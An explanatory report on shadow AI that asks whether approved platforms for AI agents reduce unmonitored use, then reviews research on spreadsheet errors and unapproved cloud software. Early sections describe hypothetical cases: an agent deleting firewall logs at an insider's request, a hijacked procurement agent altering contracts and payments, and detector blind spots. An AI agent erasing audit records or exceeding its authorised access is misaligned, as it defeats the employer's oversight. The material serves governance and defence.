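# Sanctioned Sandboxes and Shadow AI: Do Approved Platforms Reduce Unmonitored Use of AI Agents?

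## The question, the terms, and how to tell a reduction from a shift

Shadow AI is the use of AI for work outside the employer's approval and monitoring. It began with employees pasting text into chatbots and now includes AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks on a computer by itself. Employers can forbid and block these agents, provide an approved platform with built-in controls, or do both. An approved platform is meant to produce substitution, in which employees move from unapproved tools to the approved one. It may instead produce risk shifting, in which the unapproved share of use falls but expected harm does not, because total use grows, use moves where the employer cannot see it, or agents fail inside the approved platform.

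### Terms

Shadow IT, the older and wider term, covers any hardware, software or online service that staff use for work without the IT department's approval. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019), a review of 107 studies, treats concealment as its defining feature, which sets it apart from systems that a business unit runs openly. Some shadow IT is end-user computing, meaning programs and data tools, above all spreadsheets, that people who are not professional developers build for their own work. Some is software as a service (SaaS), which people use over the internet by subscription or free sign-up. Some involves employees' own phones or laptops, a practice known as "bring your own device" (BYOD).

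Whether AI use counts as shadow AI depends on the account as much as the product. A managed account is issued by the employer, who can monitor it. A personal account is opened by the employee, and the employer cannot monitor it. The same chatbot can therefore be an approved tool when used through a managed account and shadow AI when used through a personal one. Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, use the term "bring your own AI" only for work done through personal accounts.

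A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent works in a loop: the model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, a paper on finding unapproved agents on Windows computers, Canale and Soulis (2026) call a program an agent if it reaches a language model, runs such a loop, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command line, a browser or an MCP server. An MCP server is a small program that connects an agent to a data source or tool through the Model Context Protocol. An agent usually has the access rights of the person who started it, so it can delete, send or overwrite whatever that person can. Its mistakes can therefore change data as well as disclose it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies,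 gives a hypothetical example. A company lets an agent write anywhere in its file system so that it can install security patches. An insider from outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both.

### What an approved platform contains

An approved platform is an AI service that the employer provides or permits, with controls. It is also called a "sanctioned sandbox", where "sanctioned" means "approved" rather than "punished". Products differ, but their parts are easiest to explain by following one request. Suppose a sales analyst asks an agent to summarise last quarter's complaints from the customer database and email the summary to a colleague.

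The analyst signs in with an account her employer manages, so the employer knows who is asking and can withdraw access when she leaves. The Australian Signals Directorate would also give the agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a register, and refuse any unregistered agent. Without a separate identity for the agent, the employer cannot tell from the records what the analyst did and what the agent did under her name.

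The platform records the prompt, each tool use and the result, and stores the record where the agent cannot edit it, which would have saved the firewall logs in the example above. These records get long and repetitive, and the agencies warn that an agent can work faster than people can monitor it.

Before the agent opens the database, the platform checks which data and tools the agent may use. The agent may need only the complaints, even if the analyst is entitled to read every customer record. The agencies recommend the smallest set of permissions that the task requires, a list of permitted tools and versions, and a person's approval for high-stakes actions. They also recommend repeating the check at every action. If the system checks only at start-up, an attacker who later takes over a component can still use the old permission.

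When the summary leaves by email, data loss prevention software checks it for sensitive content, such as client records or source code, and can raise an alert, ask the user for a justification or block the transfer. It will not detect a complaint that the agent made up. Bello and Hastings point out that technical controls can keep data in but cannot catch fabricated output.

The agent runs in isolation, on a separate machine or in a walled-off part of one, away from the analyst's own files and the rest of the network, to contain any damage. Isolation can also hide an agent from the employer. The detector that Canale and Soulis built cannot observe processes inside a virtual machine or container, so it would miss an unapproved agent that an employee had isolated, perhaps out of caution.

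Even with these controls, the six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This creates a problem for approved platforms, because staff can still give the excluded tasks to unapproved agents.

### For and against providing one

The case for providing approved AI platforms starts from why staff go around the rules. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in guidance of September 2026 that staff will keep adopting new AI services wherever security policy fails to meet business needs, as IT Pro's *You cannot manage what you do not know* reported. The NCSC's earlier guidance, *Shadow IT*, advised security teams to find and meet the need behind an unapproved tool without blaming anyone, because colleagues of a punished employee stop talking. Organisations also cannot hope to block connections to every possible AI tool, according to Chismon,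 the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*.

Interviews in Australia give this some support. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with senior staff at 27 operators of communications, energy and water networks, held between December 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees described colleagues who used public chatbots because the official tool came late, cost too much or could not handle their data, and several feared that a ban would move the use to personal phones. These are managers' beliefs about what a ban would do. The only organisation that reported no shadow AI credited early and comprehensive blocking, but the interviews cannot show whether the blocking stopped the use or moved it to phones that the managers never see.

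One modelling result that seems to favour provision may get more weight than it deserves. Bello and Hastings conclude that prohibition leaves risk close to its starting level. Their model scores each style of governance by how many of seven families of technical control are active. They define prohibition as a written ban with none of the seven, so it scores zero and the formula must return the starting level. A ban enforced with web filtering, one of the seven, would score better. The model also doesn't quantify the effect of offering staff an approved tool.

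The first argument against providing approved tools is that it will probably increase total use. Cautious employees who obeyed the old rule now have permission to start, and those who ignored it can carry on as before. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found shadow use alongside approved tools, particularly where staff thought the approved tool lacked something.

Approved platforms also carry risks of their own. Interviewees complained that suppliers switched on AI features in approved software, or changed the underlying model, without warning. One described AI analysis that could reveal a colleague's pay without anyone breaking an access rule. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a worse scenario involving agents. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, which a chatbot on an employee's private phone would not have. An attacker compromises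 a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's rights, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action.

Monitoring may itself drive people away from approved platforms. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports a field experiment on an online labour marketplace, in which workers competing for contract extensions relied less on AI when a human-resources evaluator could see them doing so. By the paper's benchmark, this visibility prevented one in four potentially successful collaborations between worker and AI. An office worker with the same fear of looking unsure could use less AI, or could use it on a personal account instead.

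### Counting users and counting harm

Both cases can be right at once, and a simple piece of accounting shows when each one wins. Expected harm is

R = N × [u × r_out + (1 − u) × r_in]

where N is total use, u is the share of it outside approved tools, and r_out and r_in are the expected harm per unit of use outside and inside. The unit can be users, sessions or tasks, as long as it stays the same throughout. The formula is true by definition. It treats use outside approved tools as unmonitored, which is a simplification, since some employers do log traffic to public chatbots.

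The numbers below are invented, and the unit is the user.

| Situation | N | u | Unmonitored users | Users on the approved platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| Provision, large growth | 300 | 40% | 120 | 180 |
| Provision, modest growth | 150 | 40% | 60 | 90 |
| Ban that half of users obey | 50 | 100% | 50 | 0 |

In the second row, the employer can truthfully report that it halved the unapproved share, u, but the number of unmonitored users rose from 80 to 120 because N tripled. Unmonitored use falls only if u falls by a larger factor than N grows. Both columns of users grew, so harm also rises unless harm per user drops.

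In the third row, unmonitored users fall by 20 but platform users rise by 70, so R falls only if 20 × r_out is greater than 70 × r_in. The expected harm from an approved user must therefore be less than two-sevenths (about 29%) of that from an unapproved one. Whether a platform achieves this depends on the controls above and on what it lets agents access.

By the same arithmetic, a ban does well at first because it leaves 50 unmonitored users and no others. With these figures, it loses that advantage only if the remaining users become more dangerous, raising r_out by at least 60%. The complaint that bans drive use underground is therefore a claim about r_out, and it needs evidence that hidden use does more harm per person.

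Both r_out and r_in change in practice. If people move their routine work to the platform but keep using their own agents for tasks it doesn't allow, r_out rises while u falls. The formula also leaves out benefits. An employer may reasonably accept a higher R in exchange for much more useful work, but it should not then say that the platform reduces risk.

Agents raise a further difficulty, because they can add to use without adding users. Canale and Soulis point out that an agent leaves behind scripts, automations and MCP servers that nobody approved, and that some of these call a model in their turn. They write the stock of such items next month as

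X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) × X(t) + ρ × A(t)

Here A is the number of employees who use unapproved agents, ρ the number of items each of them creates a month, δ the share of items that disappear each month, φ the share that are themselves agentic, and σ the rate at which those create more. If σφ exceeds δ, the stock grows exponentially. An approved platform lowers A, which slows this growth but cannot stop it. To stop it, the employer has to find and retire the items or limit what they can create. In an illustration with made-up values, raising δ from 0.05 to 0.15 stops the exponential growth, but the stock still settles at ten items per employee, ten times the level without agents. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, so the threshold is a reason to investigate but not a basis for forecasts.

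### What each kind of evidence can measure

Surveys of AI use depend on what people are willing to admit. In *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 university students about their own use of AI and that of their peers. About 60% said they used it themselves, but they put the figure for their peers at about 90%, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*. The two figures ought to be close, since the students are one another's peers. The researchers attribute the gap to shame, although students may also overestimate what others do, as the American public broadcaster KQED noted. Workers can feel similar embarrassment. Participants in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) worried that colleagues would judge them, even when they knew that AI use was common. Staff may also over-report their use where managers want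 them to use AI, as Imas agreed in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*.

This matters for any comparison before and after a platform opens. Once an approved tool exists, employees can admit to using AI without admitting to breaking the rules, so measured u may fall even if their behaviour does not change. Many surveys do not measure u. IT Pro reports Microsoft's finding that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, but this figure counts people who have used such tools and gives little indication of what share of their AI use is unapproved. *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats* (Ward, 2026) reports that 87% of executives told the software company Nutanix that shadow AI creates business risk, which is an opinion and even further from a measurement of u.

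Telemetry, the usage data that security software records automatically on networks, browsers or devices, does not depend on staff reporting their use honestly, but it covers only the devices and networks that the employer manages. Canale and Soulis describe gaps even there. Network logs show a connection to an AI provider but not which program opened it, and they miss models that run on the laptop itself. Software inventories list installed products, so they miss a home-made agent written in a few dozen lines of Python, which has no installer. In a small test on one workstation, their own detector found all 12 synthetic agents in most runs, but it caught an agent that worked intermittently in only about one scan in three. An employer's telemetry will therefore make a ban look successful if it pushes staff onto their phones, and can show a surge in use when a platform makes hidden use visible.

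Incident reports include only what somebody discovered. In IBM's 2025 study of breached organisations, which Canale and Soulis cite, one in five reported a breach involving shadow AI, but only 37% had policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI. The rest were unlikely to know if they had had such a breach. IBM also found that breaches cost $670,000 more on average at organisations with high levels of shadow AI, but those organisations may well be lax in other ways, so shadow AI may not account for the whole difference. Logging biases the comparison against the approved platform, because an error there leaves a record, while the same error on a personal account may not.

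Interviews with managers have a similar limitation, because managers can report only the agents they have heard about. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues chose interviews because they thought logs, surveys and incident data could not capture shadow AI on their own, and their participants reported no unapproved agents at any of the 27 organisations. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's scan of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. The vendor also found MCP servers on machines outside the central inventory. However, water companies and software developers are different populations, and an MCP server is not proof of an unapproved agent.

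## Spreadsheets: errors with and without official approval

Office staff were building their own programs in spreadsheets decades before chatbots could write them, and they nearly always used software their employers had approved. In the formula above, u was therefore close to zero, and the harm depended on r_in, the expected harm per unit of approved use. Researchers have studied one part of r_in, the frequency of errors, since the 1980s. Their work shows how many errors remained in approved use, but it cannot show how much harm approval prevented because they did not compare approved spreadsheet programs with unapproved ones.

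An IT department that approves and installs Excel knows who has it, but doesn't see most of what they build with it. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) cites a census by McDaid and colleagues that found 65,806 spreadsheets on the departmental servers of two organisations, with an average of more than 4,000 formulas each.

### Error rates in the laboratory

Raymond Panko, who studies human error at the University of Hawaii, has collected laboratory evidence on spreadsheet errors for many years. In a typical experiment, participants receive a word problem, such as projecting a company's income for two years, and build a spreadsheet to solve it. The problem has a known answer, so the researchers can find every mistake. They usually count a mistake only in the cell where it starts, not in later cells that inherit it.

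Across 14 such studies, 967 people working alone made errors in an average of 3.9% of cells. Professional programmers have similar error rates before testing. In four large collections of industrial code inspections, between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines were faulty. Panko therefore blames human error in general rather than Excel.

Experience seems to reduce spreadsheet errors less than one would hope. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) reports a comparison of undergraduates, business students with little spreadsheet practice, and business students with at least 250 hours of it. Their error rates were 2.2%, 2.1% and 1.1%, and the differences were not statistically significant. However, the most experienced group had only 17 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real halving of the rate. Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. In another experiment, the median participant estimated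 a 10% chance of having made an error, but 86% of participants had made one.

Small error rates matter because spreadsheets chain calculations together. Suppose a result depends on n cells, each with the same chance p of containing an error, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one is wrong is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each cell has a 1% chance of error, the chance that 100 cells contain at least one error is 63%, because 0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37. At the laboratory rate of 3.9%, the chance is 63% with 25 cells and 98% with 100. To have a 95% chance of getting all 100 cells right, a developer could make only about one error in 2,000 cells.

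Cells in real files are not independent, because people copy formulas. Someone who writes a formula for January and copies it across the year fills twelve cells but makes one decision, so n should count distinct formulas. A large corporate file could still plausibly contain a chain of 100 distinct formulas.

### Error rates in working files

*An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) reports the most detailed audit of spreadsheets in real use. It covered 50 completed spreadsheets from a varied but non-random collection. The auditors were business and engineering students and recent graduates, with about ten hours' training. They ran two checking programs, studied a map that marks each cell as a label, number, original formula or copied formula, and then read the formulas they had not yet reviewed. An audit took 3.25 hours on average, and the auditors could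 not question the people who had built the spreadsheets.

Of the 50 spreadsheets, 47 contained errors. The 483 separate mistakes affected 4,855 of 270,722 formula cells, or 1.79%. The largest group was hard-coding, in which someone types a number into a formula that should refer to another cell. Such a formula may be right until the input changes. Without the 2,111 hard-coded cells, the error rate falls to about 1.0%.

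In a separate study by the same team, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2007), two researchers independently audited each of 25 spreadsheets from five organisations, then discussed every suspicious item with the spreadsheet's developer. Only 117 of the 381 items turned out to be errors, and these were in 16 of the 25 files. Correcting 47 of the errors changed nothing, often because the wrong cell and the right cell held the same value. Most of the rest were modest, but the largest exceeded $100 million.

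These results lower the compounding estimate. If 40% of errors have no effect, as in this sample, a 1% error rate is effectively 0.6%, and the chance of a wrong result over 100 cells drops from 63% to about 45%. However, volunteers chose the files, and some of the harmless errors could affect results once the two cells hold different values.

Other audits found quite different error rates. Panko's reviews include audits by Hicks, whose team of three inspected a large model at the telephone company NYNEX, and by Lukasik, who rebuilt two models in a separate modelling language. Butler checked seven spreadsheets for the British customs and tax authority, and Lawrence and Lee reported on 30 project-finance models.

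| Evidence | Sample | How the errors came to light | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory studies in Panko | 967 people working alone | Comparison with a known answer | 3.9% of cells |
| Hicks | 1 model | Team of three, cell by cell | 1.2% of cells |
| Lukasik | 2 models | Rebuilding the model | 2.2% and 2.5% of cells |
| Butler | 7 tax spreadsheets | One inspector with software | 0.4% of formula cells |
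| Powell and colleagues | 50 working files | Software, then reading; 3.25 hours each | 1.8% of formula cells, or 1.0% without hard-coding |
| Lawrence and Lee | 30 models | Auditors' questions on the first version | 6.9% of distinct formulas |

The rates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Butler looked for errors that affected tax, while Powell's team included hard-coding that had not yet caused a wrong number. Lawrence and Lee counted the questions they asked about first versions, not errors, and the developers later revised those versions six times on average. In *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) point out that these 30 models made up 70% of the sample behind Panko's earlier average error rate of 5.2% of cells. They conclude that nobody can yet give a reliable overall rate.

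Panko's later and more often quoted figure, that intensive inspections found errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets, includes those 30 models. Leaving them out lowers it only to 91%. But people who pay for a professional audit may well choose unusually large or worrying files, so neither percentage should be applied to spreadsheets in general.

The auditors' effort also matters. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, object that Powell's auditors worked too fast, since inspectors miss many more errors above 100 to 200 lines of code an hour. This may be unfair to the typical audit, because the median file had 1,294 formulas but only 105 or 193 distinct ones, depending on the software that counted them, which is a manageable load for three hours. Aurigemma and Panko's stronger objection is that an auditor who hasn't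 talked to the developer can rarely tell that a tidy formula calculates the wrong thing.

### Which remedies work

Much of the advice on spreadsheets concerns design, such as planning the layout, separating inputs from calculations and splitting up long formulas. Experiments on this advice found modest gains. In one described by Powell and colleagues, Janvrin and Morrison taught some students a structured design method, then had all the students build a workbook of ten linked sheets. Those who used the method got 7% of the links wrong, against 10% for the others. A second experiment also found fewer linking errors but no effect on other kinds. Kruck gave students short written guides to planning, simpler formulas or testing, and each guide cut the average number of errors from 6.4 to between 4.2 and 4.6. By contrast, an unpublished study by Panko found almost no difference between spreadsheets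 with and without a separate section for assumptions.

Cell protection enforces one rule automatically by locking formulas so that users cannot type numbers over them. An Australian mining company found overwritten formulas in about 30% of its spreadsheets. According to the studies cited in Panko's 2000 review, developers used cell protection in at most half of spreadsheets.

Building spreadsheets in groups reduced errors much more. In an experiment by Panko and Halverson, 35 students working alone made errors in 4.6% of cells, and 86% of their spreadsheets contained at least one error. Fifteen groups of three doing the same task made errors in 1.0% of cells, and 27% of their spreadsheets contained an error. Few offices would put three people on every spreadsheet, so most research has looked at inspecting spreadsheets after they are built.

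| Experiment | Errors to find | One person | Three people | Checking software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panko (1999) | Planted | 63% | 83% | Not tested |
| Anderson (2004) | 15 planted | 37% | Not tested | 27% |
| Nixon and O'Hara (2001) | 17 planted | Not tested | Not tested | 27% to 84% |
| Aurigemma and Panko | 97 made by students | 56% | Not tested | 0.5% |

In Panko's 1999 experiment, students searched for errors alone and then met in threes. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) notes that the teams gained most on the errors that individuals had found hardest. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) combined the individual corrections of every possible trio of participants, without any meetings. The average trio had fixed 81% of the errors, nearly the same share as Panko's teams. The benefit therefore seems to come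 from people noticing different things rather than from discussion.

The checking programs did well on some planted errors but found almost none of the real ones. Aurigemma and Panko ran Excel's own error checker and a commercial program on 44 spreadsheets that students had built for an earlier experiment. Five students, who already knew where the errors were, judged whether the software had usefully flagged each one. It succeeded in five of 970 opportunities. Most of the errors were planning mistakes, in which the author chose the wrong calculation and entered it correctly. Software can detect a formula that differs from its neighbours, but a wrong calculation entered consistently produces no such difference.

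The test put the software at a disadvantage because it used only the flagging functions, while Powell's auditors got most of their results from the map of copied formulas. Software maps and tests together found 78% of the mistakes the auditors recorded. That figure excludes any mistakes the auditors missed, and they ran the software first, so it caught the easy ones.

The compounding formula gives a rough estimate of how much inspection helps. If the error rate is 1% and a result depends on 100 cells, the chance of at least one error is 63%. One inspector who finds 63% of the errors lowers that chance to 31%, and a team that finds 83% lowers it to 16%. At the laboratory error rate of 3.9%, the chance is still about one in two after the team's inspection.

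Inspection also takes a lot of time. Aurigemma and Panko put a commercial inspection at about 50 hours for each member of a team of three to five. Even at the 3.25 hours per spreadsheet that Powell's auditors took, checking the 65,806 files in McDaid's census would need more than 100 person-years. Organisations therefore have to choose which spreadsheets to inspect, which requires knowing which ones they have.

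### Inventories, reviews and regulators

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of accounting scandals, pushed American companies to examine their spreadsheets. It made listed companies answerable for the controls behind their financial reports, and most of them used spreadsheets to prepare those reports. In 2004 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers recommended that companies list the spreadsheets that feed their accounts, rate each by its complexity and the size of the misstatement it could cause, decide how much control the important ones need, compare this with the existing controls, and fix the gaps. The controls include restricted access, a record of changes, back-ups, and a review of the logic by someone other than the author.

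Several years on, many companies had done only part of this. *Controls over Spreadsheets for Financial Reporting in Practice* (Coster, Leon and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey of 38 listed companies that were working on compliance. Of the 24 that answered the question, 21 had no policy specific to spreadsheets. Only 39% had a documented procedure for testing whether a change was accurate, and 26% had one for tracking changes, while 87% made regular back-ups. Nearly a third of respondents said that their reviewers had little or no knowledge of the business area, which reviewers need to catch a mistake of planning. The researchers recruited through professional groups, phone calls and personal contacts, so the sample probably leans towards companies that took the subject seriously.

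The law made some failures public. Coster and colleagues cite 113 annual reports, from 77 companies, that disclosed a material weakness in spreadsheet controls between 2004 and mid-2008. The database behind this count covers more than 20,000 companies. Since auditors often find errors in individual files, either most of the errors were too small to matter to the accounts or the companies and their auditors overlooked many of them.

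In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told American banks to keep an inventory of their models and have people independent of the developers validate them. In January 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, told large banks that rely on spreadsheets for risk reporting to have end-user computing policies and apply them consistently.

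There is very little evidence that these controls lowered error rates. Coster and colleagues asked about procedures, not errors. None of the audits described above compares files from before and after a rule, or companies with and without an inventory. The case for the controls rests on the laboratory finding that independent inspection catches errors, and it applies only where somebody actually inspects the formulas. Access limits and back-ups protect formulas whether or not they are correct.

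In the audit of 25 files, Powell and colleagues saw no sign that companies took the most care with the riskiest spreadsheets. One of the best files assigned nurses and doctors to shifts, where staff would quickly notice a mistake. A financial firm's calculations of tax liabilities worth billions were among the worst. Developers' most common excuse for poor work was time pressure.

One small consulting firm provided five spreadsheets with no errors. Powell's team credited the firm's highly educated staff and a culture that demanded excellence. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008), a follow-up on the firm, argues that nobody produces a large error-free spreadsheet by luck, and that the result implies repeated cell-by-cell testing or some method that researchers don't yet know. The firm volunteered only five files, so it may have picked its best work.

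### JPMorgan, 2012

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office lost more than $6.2 billion on credit derivatives in 2012, in trades known as the "London Whale" after the size of one trader's positions. The case partly involved value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on rare days. Banks limit VaR, so a lower estimate lets traders hold larger positions.

In January 2012 the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published emails from that month about a replacement model among the exhibits in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). In one, the sender recommends that colleagues "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". In another, the sender estimates that the new method would cut the office's VaR from more than $115 million to about $76 million, and expects the limit problems to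 stop as soon as it takes effect. The portfolio's positions grew from $51 billion at the end of December to $157 billion at the end of March.

The new model ran on a series of Excel files, and someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next by hand, according to the bank's own investigation, which Kwak cites in *The Importance of Excel* (2013). The bank's Model Review Group noticed the manual process and called it "error prone" and "not easily scalable", according to ISG's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013). The bank approved the model anyway and never automated the calculation, the trade magazine CFO reported. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a digest of the Senate findings, adds that the analyst who wrote the model worked for the traders and had no experience building VaR models, and that this broke no bank policy.

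The most serious error emerged only after the bank had stopped relying on the model. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet subtracted the old value from the new one and divided the difference by their sum. The developer had meant to divide by their average, which is half the sum, so every movement came out at half its size. The bank's investigators thought the error had probably halved the estimated volatility and so lowered VaR.

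The traders' positions caused the losses, not the formula, and it is hard to say how much a correct figure would have changed. The office had responded to a breached limit by pressing for a new model, and might have found another way around the limit if the figure had been higher. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013) counts at least four models in about 15 months. Still, the reviewers had identified the weakness in advance, and the bank treated their approval as final when the spreadsheet needed fixing first. An independent team that rebuilt the calculation would have had a good chance of finding the factor-of-two error.

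### Public Health England, 2020

The second failure occurred in autumn 2020 at Public Health England, then the government's health protection agency, without any pressure to produce a convenient number. The process that passed positive COVID-19 tests to the official statistics and to contact tracers used Excel files in the old XLS format, which holds at most 65,536 rows. When a file reached the limit, the remaining cases did not get through. On 3 October the agency announced that it had missed 15,841 cases from the preceding days and that none had been referred to the tracers.

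Researchers disagree about the harm. The error happened to hit some areas of England much harder than others, and the economists Fetzer and Graeber compared what happened next in each. The *Non-Technical Summary* of their paper attributes more than 1,500 deaths to the error. Public Health England called the estimates "misleading", as reported in City A.M.'s *Excel glitch "propelled England to a different stage of the pandemic"*. In *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), a team that included the agency's successor, later used the contact-tracing records to measure infections, hospital admissions and deaths directly. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a review of research on pandemic measures, found one natural experiment on the failure of the tracing system. It rated that study's quality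 as high and its results as "not suggestive" of an effect. The number of deaths could therefore be anywhere from too few to detect to well over a thousand.

The cause of the error is much clearer than the harm it did. The agency itself ran the process and chose the file format, so a ban on unapproved tools would have made no difference. Access limits and data loss prevention would not have helped either, since no unauthorised person touched the data and none of it leaked. Comparing the number of records sent with the number received would have revealed the missing records on the first day.

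### AI agents that build spreadsheets

AI agents now build whole spreadsheets, and they make some of the same mistakes found in older audits. *MBABench* (2026) tests agents on complete finance tasks and uses a language model to grade the results. In one workbook, the grader flagged a timeline whose years and months were typed in instead of calculated from the model's start date. The timeline looks correct until someone changes that date. This is hard-coding, the most common error in Powell's 50 files. The error covered 98 cells, so it could count as one mistake or 98. The same ambiguity makes the older audits hard to compare.

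The benchmark's designers tested the grader both on errors planted in correct solutions and on complete attempts by agents. This partly answers Aurigemma and Panko's objection that planted errors make checking software look more accurate than it is. However, a benchmark with set tasks cannot measure the error rate of the workbooks that companies rely on. That would require repeating Powell's audit on files that agents built.

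An employer that approves such an agent gets a log of which workbooks people asked for and what the agent did to produce them, which approving Excel never provided. Staff also have less reason to upload a sheet of customer details to a public chatbot. But the log won't distinguish wrong formulas from right ones, and logs from approved agents that write code or send email won't distinguish mistakes from correct work either. If the agent lets staff build twice as many models with the same error rate and the same amount of checking, the employer will have twice as many errors, even though all the work is done on the approved platform.

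An AI grader could also make inspection cheap enough to use on ordinary files. In the experiments with teams, three inspectors beat one because they missed different errors, so an AI grader would be most useful if it missed different errors from whoever built the sheet. If the same model builds the workbook and checks it, it may misread the task the same way both times, and the students' errors suggest that misread tasks are a large part of the problem.

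## Unapproved cloud software and what firms do when they find it

IT departments often do not know which cloud software employees use, whereas with spreadsheets they chose the program and lost track only of what people built in it. The unapproved share, u, is therefore well above zero for cloud software, and an employer can try to lower it by offering an approved service.

### How cloud services get past the IT department

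Before SaaS, a department that wanted a new program usually needed a server, an installation and a purchase order, and at least one of these went through the IT department. A SaaS provider runs the program on its own machines and delivers it through the browser. An employee who needs to send a client a large file can open a free account in a few minutes with an email address. If she needs more space, she can pay a small monthly fee by credit card and expense it. Her colleagues join when she shares a folder. Klotz and colleagues list the ease of use of such services and the low starting cost of rented software among the reasons departments get their own software.

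They also repeat two claims about scale, that 80% of employees use unapproved software and that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much there is. Both come from the trade press, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the usual ways of looking for unapproved software can miss a lot of it. An IT department can scan laptops for installed programs, read help-desk requests, survey staff or review how its systems fit together. A scan misses services that run in a browser, much as it misses home-made AI agents. People who set up their own service have little reason to call the help desk. Surveys depend on staff recognising that a tool is unapproved, and in one study that Klotz and colleagues cite, 80% of the employees who broke IT standards did not know they were doing so. Network logs do catch browser services, but someone has to separate the work services from everything else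 people open in a browser.

### What the research covers

Klotz and colleagues use the term "business-managed IT" for software that a department buys or runs openly, either in agreement with the IT department or by splitting the duties with it. Covert software can become business-managed IT, as when the IT department finds a sales team's secret customer database and lets the team keep it.

They sorted the themes of their 107 publications into causes, outcomes and forms of governance. The percentages below are the shares of publications that discuss each theme.

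| Category | Main themes |
|---|---|
| Causes | Official systems fall short (41%); IT and business departments misunderstand each other (41%); personal ambition and colleagues' example (30%); slow IT department (21%); easy access to technology (21%); expected savings (19%) |
| Benefits | Productivity (33%); innovation (25%); flexibility (16%); user satisfaction (11%); collaboration (9%) |
| Risks | Security and privacy (33%); poor integration and inconsistent data (28%); duplicated effort (26%); loss of control (22%); dependence on a few people (15%) |
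| Governance of covert and open software | Policies (27%); monitoring (22%); training (11%); closing the gaps in official systems (5%) |
| Governance of open software only | Sorting systems by importance or risk (22%); shared responsibility (21%); takeover by IT (16%); leaving the system with the department (11%); shutting it down (3%) |

These shares measure researchers' attention, not how often a cause operates or how much harm a risk does. Most of the publications rest on interviews and case studies, and only five report experiments. The answers also depend on whom the researchers asked. In one study of cloud services, all ten IT managers mentioned security threats, but only four of the ten business managers did.

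Only one publication in twenty discusses closing the gaps in official systems, which is the idea behind an approved platform, and the evidence on it is mixed. Several authors expect better official tools to reduce shadow IT. But a study by Haag and colleagues, cited in the review, found that users and non-users of a shadow system rated the official system as equally useful. Haag's team concluded that improving the official system would probably not stop the shadow use. The comparison does not establish this, because nobody in the study received a better official system. The two groups may have differed in how well they knew the alternatives, or in ambition, since other research in the review describes shadow IT users as more goal-oriented than their colleagues.

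Klotz and colleagues favour controlled use of such software over an outright ban, partly because a ban could damage motivation and innovation. They accept that a strict ban may be reasonable for critical processes and in highly regulated businesses.

### Why staff break the rules

Researchers have tested two main explanations. According to deterrence theory, people weigh the chance and severity of punishment, including informal punishment such as colleagues' disapproval. Neutralisation theory, which comes from criminology, concerns people who accept a rule but excuse themselves from it in advance. An employee may plead necessity ("I had a deadline") or loyalty ("it helps the company"), or use the "metaphor of the ledger", which treats good work as credit that offsets an occasional breach. If deterrence works, an employer should monitor more and punish more reliably, but if excuses matter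 more, it should answer them or remove the deadline problem that makes them plausible.

*A new perspective on neutralization and deterrence* (Silic, Barlow and Back, 2017) surveyed employees of four organisations and examined their intentions to use shadow IT and their actual use. The excuse known as the metaphor of the ledger predicted both. Neutralisation and deterrence also affected how much shame people felt, which suggests that the threat of punishment may work partly through shame. Including actual use makes this a stronger test than asking about intentions alone, but it cannot establish that the excuse came first, because people who already use a forbidden tool have good reason to adopt the excuse afterwards.

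The evidence for deterrence is weaker. In *Understanding Shadow IT usage intention*, an online survey that recruited mainly through LinkedIn, people intended to use shadow IT if they expected it to be useful and easy to use and if others around them approved, but sanctions had no effect on their intentions. *Shadow IT Behavior of Financial Executives in Germany and Italy* tested the effects of severe sanctions and of information about the risk of a breach. The Italian executives reacted as the researchers had predicted, but among the Germans, a habit of self-service outweighed both awareness of security risks and a strong policy.

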